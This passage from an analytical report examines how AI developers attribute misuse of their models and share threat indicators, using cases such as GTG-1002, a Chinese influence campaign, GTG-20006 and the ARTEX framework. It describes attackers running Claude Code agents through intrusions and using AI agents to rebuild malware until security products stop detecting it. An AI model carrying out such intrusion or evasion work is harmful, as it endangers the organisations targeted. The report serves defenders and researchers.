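Investigators may identify an operator without learning who directed the work. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic never learned the operator's real name and could say only that the content was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. In the French case, it named the company but not the customers who commissioned the articles. It identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group's scouting of foreign governments and collection of military documents resemble work for a state, but it confined its hands-on intrusions to victims inside China.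 Anthropic calls this activity espionage but does not name a sponsor.

Prompts are often better evidence of an actor's origin than the content it publishes, because it doesn't write them for an audience. OpenAI banned accounts that drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong. The users prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. A careful actor could fake both clues, but it would have to keep up the pretence in conversations it didn't expect anyone to read.

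Investigators used to take custom tools and simultaneous attacks on many victims as signs of a state, because few others could afford the staff. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, since a lone hacktivist with stolen API keys can run such a campaign. Investigators therefore depend more on targets and motives, which are often ambiguous. For example, a technology company's files interest both spies and extortionists.

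### Stating confidence

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who for many years ran the CIA office that wrote such estimates, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

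Kent proposed tying words to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. Some colleagues objected that numbers suggested a precision the evidence didn't have. Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. His scheme did not become official, but *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, also ties words to numbers. In it, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%.

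The directive separates probability, which is how likely an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She can also judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. High confidence does not mean certainty, as American analysts noted in their 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme.

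AI developers use both vocabularies. OpenAI writes that a scam "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that a propaganda account "likely" originated in Russia. It doesn't give the range of probability each term covers, so readers can tell that it is more confident about Cambodia, but not how confident it is in either case.

Confidence levels are most helpful when they apply to one specific claim. Anthropic investigated an operation that used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. It described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the actor was a contractor and not state security itself. Because the low confidence applies only to the contractor claim, a reader can doubt that claim and still accept the alignment.

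### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. CyberScoop confused targets with breaches when it reported that the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations".

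The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the work into tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude, collected the results and moved on to the next stage. Claude worked mostly with ordinary open-source security tools, and Anthropic considers the way the attackers combined them more novel than the tools themselves.

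People chose the targets and approved the important steps, deciding when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take in the end. In its summary post of the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

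Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but its wording varies. In the full report the figure is a share of "tactical" work, and people account for 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the post it is a share of the whole campaign, so these can't all be the same quantity. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work in the two examples. Their share must be far larger if we include building the framework, because Klein told CyberScoop that people did this and that it was the hardest part of the system. The estimate is best read as a rough share of the activity once an attack was running.

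Anthropic based its assessment of Claude's role on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than anyone could type. Claude also received far more text than it produced, which suggests that it was sorting through stolen data rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of how much judgment Claude exercised, since a simple script can also send several requests a second.

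The first version of Anthropic's post gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day. By then Mike Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, had used the wrong figure in an SC Media commentary, *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, to ask how the attackers could have afforded the requests and initially avoided detection. Outsiders with no data of their own carry the developer's mistakes into their analysis.

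The attribution is also hard to follow from the publications alone. In the full report Anthropic simply calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Only in the post does it say that it assesses this "with high confidence", and it gives its reasons in neither. Klein gave some of them to CyberScoop:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors.
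- Its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- It mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.
- At one point during the operation, it appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. Regular hours suggest paid staff, and together with the holiday they point towards China. But employees of a private Chinese company would keep the same schedule, and another country's hackers could imitate it. The targets would also interest other intelligence services. The overlap with known state groups would be the strongest evidence if it is as specific as a shared server, but Klein didn't say what overlapped. The public evidence therefore supports an origin in China better than it supports state sponsorship, and the "high confidence" depends mostly on what Anthropic withheld.

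### The dispute over the report

The most common complaint was that defenders could do nothing with the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained no indicators and nothing actionable, and that the attackers' techniques were "off-the-shelf" and already had detections. In The Stack, a researcher known as djnn listed what such a report normally includes: domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails, the attackers' tools, a mapping of their techniques to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and recommendations. Anthropic mentioned network scanners and password crackers but did not name any.

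The Stack contrasted this with a report that the security firm Volexity published on 8 October. Volexity assessed with "a high degree of confidence" that a hacking group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. It published indicators and explained its reasoning, which rested on the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. It also acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of a model.

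Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, and had chosen not to publish them. If so, those recipients could act on the findings, but a company without an agreement could not check whether the same attackers had been in its network. Outsiders have only Klein's word for what Anthropic shared.

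Beaumont's criticisms partly weaken each other. If the attackers used common tools that security products already detect, defenders would have learned little from the fingerprints of those tools. The addresses of the attackers' servers might have been more useful, although two months had passed since Anthropic detected the campaign and indicators lose value with time.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but wanted different information. According to CyberScoop, she asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how the chains of agents had worked, where the model had hallucinated, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic answered some of this by listing the approval points and describing the invented findings, but it did not say how often Claude was wrong or how much time the attackers lost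 checking its claims. Examples of prompts and code, unlike indicators, would have answered her questions, but they might also have helped other attackers copy the method. Publishing a failure rate would have carried little such risk, and it is hard to see why Anthropic left it out.

Other critics doubted Anthropic's account or its motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Meta released open models, so he also had an interest, and neither company's interests settle what happened on Claude. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to detect them, and speculated that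 they had wanted to be seen. Later cases make the choice of an American model less surprising. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement gave ChatGPT secret status reports, and the students in GTG-10007 also used Claude.

The critics showed that readers in November 2025 could not use the report to defend a network or confirm its main claims, but they did not show that any of those claims was false. Within a day of publication, Bell wrote that it would help to have indicators for independent researchers, statements from victims, confirmation by a government, and validation by a third party. He thought the scenario plausible, and noted that a success rate of 10 to 17% of targets was low for a sophisticated state operation. This could mean that the targets had good defences or that the AI was less capable than the headlines suggested.

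Anthropic published indicators for many of its cases in September 2026. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded the move, although Anthropic still gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that the press would blame Claude for the attacks without noting that they were known only because Anthropic had investigated them. He said companies will stop publishing if nobody encourages or requires them to do it.

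### China's "cyber special operations"

In February 2026 OpenAI described a case with far more public evidence. It had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, though it doesn't explain how it made that link. The user mainly wanted help editing status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme of covert propaganda and harassment against critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

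In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan had six elements, including fake complaints from foreign residents and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which covered five of the six elements and described a campaign already running.

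According to the status report, the operation had launched a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts posting it were created in the same weeks. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, which suggests that the same people had corrected their Japanese.

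A rare phrase is strong evidence for the same reason that a rare trait is useful in clustering. Strangers are very unlikely to have invented the same hashtag in the same weeks and attached it to the themes in the user's plan.

One X account connected this campaign to others. In November it posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only earlier activity, in January, was nine replies insulting the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports listed both as targets. The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognised the name from the logo of a site it had exposed in May 2024 as part of Spamouflage. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023, so the website supports the attribution of the user's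 account.

Other matches are weaker evidence. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023, so the user could have read about it. OpenAI also found an X account posing as Jie's funeral committee, but did not attribute it to any particular operation. The user also claimed that mass reporting had led X to restrict the account of a critic named Hui Bo. The account was restricted, but only X could say why.

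The posts and images that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models, and an artist's page on Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. According to the user, the teams ran Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, and one monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, so OpenAI's refusal probably did little to stop it. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

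Nobody outside the programme can check some of the figures in the paperwork, such as 300 operators in one province, and officials have reasons to inflate the numbers they report to superiors. In the same paperwork, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or about 0.3%, are listed as receiving over 300 shares or comments. That figure is more believable because it is embarrassing. It also fits what investigators could see, which was single-digit views for the anti-Takaichi videos on YouTube and no more than 108 for any meme on Pixiv. Investigators could see only part of the campaign, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

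### What an outsider can check

The two cases differ mainly in where the evidence is. An influence operation must publish its content to have any effect, while an intruder tries to leave no trace visible outside the victim's network.

| | GTG-1002 | "Cyber special operations" |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence outside the developer's logs | Victims' private networks | Public posts, accounts and websites |
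| What an outsider could check at publication | That the methods were technically plausible | The hashtag, account creation dates, view counts and earlier reports on the same targets |
| What outsiders had to take on trust | The victims, AI's share of the work, the link to the Chinese state | The user's prompts and identity, staff numbers, offline harassment, the use of other models |

Even in the influence case, an outsider who searches for the hashtag can confirm only that the posts exist and when they appeared. To connect them to Chinese law enforcement, the outsider has to trust OpenAI about what the user typed and who the user was. Public evidence also disappears as platforms delete accounts, so a check that was easy in November may be impossible a year later.

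Cyber cases are easier to check when a second investigator has evidence from the victims' side. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks two months before Anthropic published its case on GTG-20006, so readers could compare the findings of two companies with different evidence. Bell was still waiting for a second source on GTG-1002 when he wrote his commentary.

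## Indicators: what they reveal, how they are shared and how quickly they expire

An investigation leaves a developer with traces that others could recognise, such as the addresses the actor connected from, the domains it registered and the files it built. Another company can search its own records for these without knowing anything else about the case. The search's usefulness depends mostly on how hard the traces are for the actor to replace and how quickly they reach the company.

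### What a trace costs to replace

In his 2013 blog post *The Pyramid of Pain*, the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble losing them causes attackers. He reasoned that a defender who detects an indicator and responds quickly enough takes it away from the attacker. An attacker can recover from some losses in a few seconds, while others force it to learn a new way of working. The examples in the table come from the operations Anthropic described in September 2026.

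| Kind of indicator | Bianco's label for changing it | What the actor must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Trivial | Alter any part of the file | An Iranian-linked actor's build program renamed parts of its malware's code and inserted dummy functions |
| Internet address | Easy | Use another proxy or rented server | The addresses from which the hacktivist GTG-50029 worked |
| Domain name | Simple | Register a new name and set it up | A shop for stolen card data on a domain imitating the French national police |
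| Network or host artefact | Annoying | Find out what gave the software away and change it | An Iranian actor's malware that posed as a Windows font service, always in the same place on the disk |
| Tool | Challenging | Find or write new software and learn to use it | GTG-50029's own program for finding exposed API keys |
| TTPs | Tough | Adopt a different way of working | Tricking victims into approving a sign-in on the attacker's device |

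Indicators at the lower levels are as easy to replace as their labels suggest. DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part IV* (2025) describes a cluster of malware delivery domains that had over 2,800 members in July 2025. By early December, the firm had found more than 1,900 other domains that it suspects belong to the cluster. That is about a dozen new domains a day, so blocking any one of them would hardly have slowed the operators down.

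AI matters more for tools, which used to take a lot of work to write. In a single campaign GTG-50029, probably one person, wrote an exploit for WordPress websites as well as its own key scanner and search engine. An actor who can do that can also replace a tool that defenders have learned to recognise. TTPs seem to have kept more of their value. Anthropic notes that the attacks in its report relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely new technique.

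Bianco's ranking doesn't measure how often an indicator causes a false alarm, and the most durable indicators are often the most ambiguous. A file fingerprint matches almost nothing except that file, but employees legitimately approve sign-ins on another device every day. One Iranian actor's scripts for stealing mailboxes copied the identifiers of Microsoft's Outlook program, so their traffic looked to the server like an ordinary Outlook user's. Defenders would have to combine a trace like this with another, such as the sudden download of an entire mailbox.

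Security firms know that their lists of indicators are incomplete. In a post about ACR Stealer, a program that steals browser passwords, Microsoft (2026) told organisations to treat the published indicators and techniques as representative, because other campaigns were probably active. A company that finds none of the listed domains in its records could therefore still have been compromised.

### Traces that only a developer can see

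AI developers can also use three kinds of indicator that a firewall never encounters.

Linked accounts are the easiest indicators for an actor to replace. One Iranian actor spread its malware development across 16 free Claude accounts. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers in bulk for training another model. At the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, that is about 850 per account. Banning one such account has almost no effect unless the developer also bans the others.

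An account linked to a group that misuses AI may not have been used for the misuse itself. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was writing software for an attack drone swarm, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

Prompt patterns, the basis of Anthropic's behavioural signatures, include recurring phrases and instructions, and fixed formats. A Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders used internal templates with a heading for "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage over a person. Another, which wrote briefings for Chinese officials, had a rule to replace "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities". In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, one actor loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions.

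These indicators last because the actor doesn't know which ones the developer is looking for. If they were published, the actor could change most of them in a minute. Official vocabulary may last longer, since the operator's superiors probably expect it in the finished document. But scholars and journalists who study Chinese propaganda use the same words, so the vocabulary is useful only alongside other evidence.

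Agent workflows are the instructions and files that let a model work through a long task with little supervision. Actors now write "skills", which are reusable instructions for a recurring job, and keep memory files that carry an operation from one session to the next. The students in GTG-10007 stored target lists, stolen credentials and standing orders this way, and ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule. GTG-50020, which attacked AI companies, kept a file for each target that launched parallel agents and put their findings into a report. Anthropic published a list of such skills as an appendix.

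A workflow takes weeks of adjustment, so an actor who loses an account is likely to load the same workflow files into the next one. The developer can then recognise the actor even if the email address, payment card and location are new. The actor can have a model reword the files in minutes, but changing the order of the steps and the division of work is harder. Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover behaviour typical of its highest-risk actors.

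### How long an indicator stays useful

An indicator helps to block an attack only between the day defenders put it to use and the day the actor abandons it:

useful life = time the actor keeps the trace − (time to detect + time to review + time to deploy)

Suppose an actor uses a domain for 14 days. Investigators detect it after 6 days, spend 3 days checking that it is really malicious, and need 2 days to get it into the filters that block it. The useful life is 14 − (6 + 3 + 2) = 3 days, so the actor had free use of the domain for almost four-fifths of its life. The result is sensitive to small changes:

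| Situation | Actor keeps the domain | Detect | Review | Deploy | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14 days | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 days |
| Quicker review | 14 days | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 days |
| Immediate deployment | 14 days | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 days |
| Partner receives it a day after review and needs 2 days to check it again | 14 days | 6 | 3 + 1 + 2 | 2 | None |
| Actor changes domains weekly | 7 days | 6 | 3 | 2 | None: 4 days too late |

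Companies can deploy an indicator fastest when they find it themselves and control a product that can use it. After investigating hackers who redirected people's web traffic to malware, Google added the domains, web addresses and file fingerprints to Safe Browsing, its list of unsafe web resources. The review before listing is harder to shorten because it keeps harmless sites off the list.

An AI developer may also gain time at the start. If an actor uses a model to help register a domain, the developer might detect the domain two days before it goes live. After three days of review and two of deployment, the block would start on the third day of use and be useful for 11 days instead of 3. In most published cases, however, investigators recognised the operation only after it had been running for some time.

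An expired indicator can still reveal a past intrusion. In May 2025, the FBI and CISA (2025) published indicators for LummaC2, a program that steals passwords. The oldest dated from November 2023 and were probably useless for blocking. A company with logs from that period could still search them for the indicators, find an infection it had missed and change the stolen passwords. An old address left on a blocklist does harm, though, if the hosting company has since given it to somebody else.

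### GTG-20006: malware that rebuilds itself

The calculation uses a fixed value for how long the actor keeps a trace. But GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking group that broke into companies running hotel Wi-Fi, shortened that time whenever defenders succeeded.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and think tanks. The group was particularly interested in drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it took apart over several days. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

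The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected any of the malware it had deployed. When a product detected a program, the agents identified the part that triggered the detection, changed it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until no product detected it. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers, from which its victims' devices would download it. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the skills that drove these workflows.

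A detection against such a system works only until the agents notice it and finish rebuilding, however early defenders deploy it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the rebuilding took. Suppose it took six hours, and defenders needed 11 days to find, review and block each new version, as in the earlier example. They would block the current version for 6 of every 270 hours, or about 2% of the time. Cutting the 11 days to one would raise that share to 20%, but defenders would still have to start again with every version.

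Some of the group's programs also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so a new detection would not have reached a machine that was already infected.

Anthropic concludes that AI has turned the cost of this contest back onto defenders, although it says that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". There are several reasons to think the advantage is smaller than the calculation implies:

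- A detection that works for six hours can still alert every customer whose machine has the file and still receives updates.
- The agents rebuilt the programs, but the programs still had to get onto a victim's device and send data back. A new file fingerprint doesn't hide a redirected hotel connection or an unexpected sign-in.
- The rebuilding used Claude, so Anthropic was in a position to see work that no antivirus company could. Banning the accounts interrupts the process until the group connects the workflow to another model.

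Anthropic published a list of indicators and the names of the group's malware: five Windows programs, a renamed piece of Android spyware and a set of iPhone exploits. Firewalls can't match malware names, but the names stay the same from version to version, so analysts can use them to connect Anthropic's case with other firms' reports on the same programs.

### What Anthropic published for other cases

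Critics of the GTG-1002 report complained that it contained no indicators. The September 2026 report lists them for many of its cases, and the contents of each list depend on who could act on the information.

| Case | What Anthropic published | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Telegram group numbers, attackers' internet addresses, places where they stored stolen data | Security teams, Telegram, hosting companies |
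| GTG-50029, the hacktivist | Internet addresses, and the domains and services the actor controlled | Possible victims, hosting companies |
| French fake news network | The shared deployment identifier, and a sample of the roughly 70 sites with their X accounts | Hosting companies, X |
| Malaysian election platform | Domains, hosting addresses, code repositories, fake accounts | Social networks, code-hosting sites |
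| Bangladeshi fake news operation | Names of its scripts and the format of its output | Other AI developers, video platforms |
| Chinese files on religious leaders | Features of the templates, official vocabulary, categories of target | Other AI developers, threatened communities |
| Iranian phishing and spyware developer | Traces on infected computers, Telegram control channels, network behaviour | Security teams |

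Several of these indicators are short-lived. An attacker's internet address from the spring would probably have been out of use by September, when Anthropic published it after disrupting the activity.

Recipients can also misread the items on a published list. For the surveillance vendor S2T, Anthropic listed hashtags that the vendor's software had tracked and warned that they were not indicators of the actor. A social network that flagged everyone using those hashtags would have flagged the people under surveillance. Anthropic also listed fake account names that the operator had prepared, and noted that it did not think anyone had used them in an operation.

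For the French network, Anthropic published only a sample of the indicators and offered the full list separately. For the Bangladeshi operation, it also shared indicators with the platforms that carried the videos. Publishing only a sample limits what readers can check, but the platforms need complete lists more than the public does. A complete public list would also show the operator which sites Anthropic had missed.

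### Formats and markings

Security companies receive too many indicators to copy by hand. The usual format for exchanging them between machines is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to match, such as a domain name, and the date from which it is valid. The sender can add an expiry date and a confidence level from 0 to 100. Other records link the indicator to a malware family, a campaign or an actor. The FBI and CISA, for example, supplied the LummaC2 indicators as STIX files alongside the written advisory.

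The optional expiry date is the end of the useful life in the calculation above. If the sender leaves it out, the recipient has to guess when to remove the indicator. Removing it too early exposes the recipient to the attacker again, while removing it too late may block whoever has the address next.

STIX has standard records for the traces that security companies traditionally exchange (files, addresses, domains and user accounts), but none for a prompt or an agent's skill. Developers can add their own record types, but a recipient's software will ignore them unless both sides have agreed on what they mean. So for now, an AI developer can send a malicious domain straight to a partner's filters, but will often have to explain a prompt pattern in prose.

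The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it, and the current version has five labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients if they need the information to protect themselves.
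- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

TLP labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own. A recipient who breaks one mostly risks being left out of future sharing. The choice of label also affects how long an indicator stays useful. Attackers can read a TLP:CLEAR list too, so publication may prompt them to drop a domain they would otherwise have kept for another week. A more restrictive label keeps the indicator useful for longer but leaves everyone outside the sharing group unprotected.

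### Private agreements and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that want more certainty sign agreements on what they will share, what the recipient may do with it and who is liable for mistakes. These agreements matter to AI developers because much of their evidence is personal data. An attacker's server address is easy to share, but privacy law may cover a user's email address, payment details or conversations, even when the user is a criminal. This is one reason developers are likely to share external traces more freely than traces from their own platforms.

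Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. Different members see different parts of the same actors' activity, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator showed.

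Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works, because the Forum doesn't publish what its members exchange. Its reach is also limited, because an attacker who uses only models from a non-member, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, will not show up in the members' logs.

### Government channels

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the legal basis for much of this sharing. As a guest explains on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast, it allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. It covers both indicators of compromise and TTPs. The Act also protects companies that follow its rules from some lawsuits and requires them to remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

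The Act covers only some of the misuse an AI developer finds. Its definitions concern threats to information systems, so they cover an actor who uses Claude to break into a company, but probably not one who uses it to write fifty fake comments on an electricity tariff. A developer that shares evidence about propaganda or fraud may therefore need a different legal basis.

The law has also become less dependable. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it for months at a time, which makes it hard for companies to plan a permanent exchange around its protection.

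CISA, the agency that traditionally ran such exchanges with industry, has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, according to Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 June* (2026). Pellera also reported that the division responsible for coordinating with companies was closing, that the council that gave this work its legal basis had not been replaced, and that industry partners described the relationship as at a standstill. Pellera sells security services and benefits when customers doubt the government's help, so its description may be somewhat pessimistic.

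The government was still producing intelligence in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying the capabilities of American models, according to CyberScoop. CyberScoop also reports that the FBI's cyber strategy commits the bureau to using AI to sort large datasets, map attackers' infrastructure and decide which victims to notify first. These tools could shorten the review step if they are accurate.

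### The FBI's ARTEX alert

The FBI's 13 November alert about ARTEX is a good example of what a government can add. A user of ARTEX describes the goal in plain language, and AI agents search for weaknesses, exploit them and take data. The tool has no model of its own, so the user connects one from an outside provider. A developer called Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the developer says it was meant only for authorised security testing.

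NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) notes that the FBI marked its public alert TLP:CLEAR, so any company could use it without an agreement. According to the security firm Arete, the alert contained TTPs and indicators of compromise. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) adds that an independent researcher known as MalwareMustDie released free detection rules.

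The FBI dated the first attacks to August or earlier, at least ten weeks before its alert, so any address the attackers used in August was probably out of date by then. The FBI's advice about behaviour should last longer. It recommended watching for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or privileges, and large transfers of data. ARTEX is noisy enough for this to work. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts found that attack tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier as the tools and their underlying models improve.

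The speed of attacks is the larger problem. In some cases the attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Defenders cannot collect, review and distribute a new indicator that quickly, so it can only help later victims. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, used ARTEX against about 140 targets in 11 days. In the example above, defenders needed 11 days to deploy an indicator, by which time that campaign would have been over.

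Autumn-27 took the ARTEX code off GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO stayed in circulation. By early November, the security firm Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. This gives defenders a list of servers to watch, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and the list omits panels that attackers have hidden.

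ARTEX also shows how much AI developers can contribute. Because its code is public, developers can read the instructions ARTEX sends to models and search their own traffic for them. But the FBI found that the instances under attackers' control mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards when users described the work as security testing. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models also work with ARTEX, would see only the remaining activity. Perhaps for this reason, the FBI asked victims for evidence about the AI infrastructure behind the attacks as well as the usual logs.

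On the day of the alert, Amazon published findings from its decoy servers, which had recorded ARTEX agents from 3 October to 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, attackers used stolen AI keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the activity came from several separate groups linked to China.

Some of the press coverage was less careful than the alert. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA reported that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software company, gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 customer systems further down the chain. But NDTV Profit described attempted sign-ins, and iAfrica, citing Microsoft and the security firm Huntress, distinguished between the 2,250 attempts and at least 162 compromises, about 7%. The Vanguard USA also wrote that Vapor Panda breached its 140 targets, while iAfrica reports that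 the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. A security team deciding how urgently to respond should read the original alert.

### What studies of threat feeds found

Companies have bought and exchanged lists of indicators, called threat feeds, for years, and researchers have tested how good the feeds are. Two studies are especially relevant to AI developers.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Vector Guo Li and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious file fingerprints, from both free and paid sources. The address data covered almost eight months from December 2017. Most of the feeds overlapped little, even when they claimed to cover the same kind of threat.

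To measure coverage, the team used a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive comes from computers scanning the internet for targets. The feeds of scanning addresses together listed only about 2% of the scanners that the telescope recorded. Most scanners never break into anything, so a customer would not have missed 98% of attacks, but could not have assumed that an unlisted address was safe. Some feeds also included addresses belonging to popular websites or to networks that deliver content for many unrelated sites, and blocking these automatically would have cut off legitimate services.

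In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators of two leading vendors of paid threat intelligence with each other and with four large open feeds. They found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups that both claimed to track, the vendors' indicators overlapped by an average of 2.5 to 4%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average a month after the other, by which time an owner who keeps a domain for 14 days would have abandoned it.

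The overlap between two vendors' lists can give a rough idea of how much both miss. Suppose each lists 1,000 traces of one group, and 30 traces are on both lists. If the lists were independent random samples, the second vendor, having found 3% of the first vendor's traces, would presumably have found about 3% of all the group's traces, which would put the total at about 33,000. Real vendors have different customers in different countries, which reduces the overlap and makes this estimate too high. Even so, a customer who buys one vendor's feed is probably getting a small share of the group's traces.

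Bouwman's team also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. Gaps in coverage bothered them less than the researchers expected. They were shortest of analysts' time, and they valued intelligence that fitted into their work without wasting that time. They judged their sources informally, without measuring how many attacks an indicator had stopped.

The finding about coverage probably applies even more strongly to AI developers. Two security firms can find the same malicious server, but a Claude account exists only at Anthropic, so developers' lists of accounts can hardly overlap. Two developers will often recognise the same actor only through a domain, a workflow or a tip.

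When an AI developer catches an attack in preparation, its indicators may arrive earlier than those in the feeds. Published cases are inconclusive. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks two months before Anthropic did, but either company may have warned its partners much earlier. Researchers can't repeat Bouwman's comparison while developers share most of their indicators privately.

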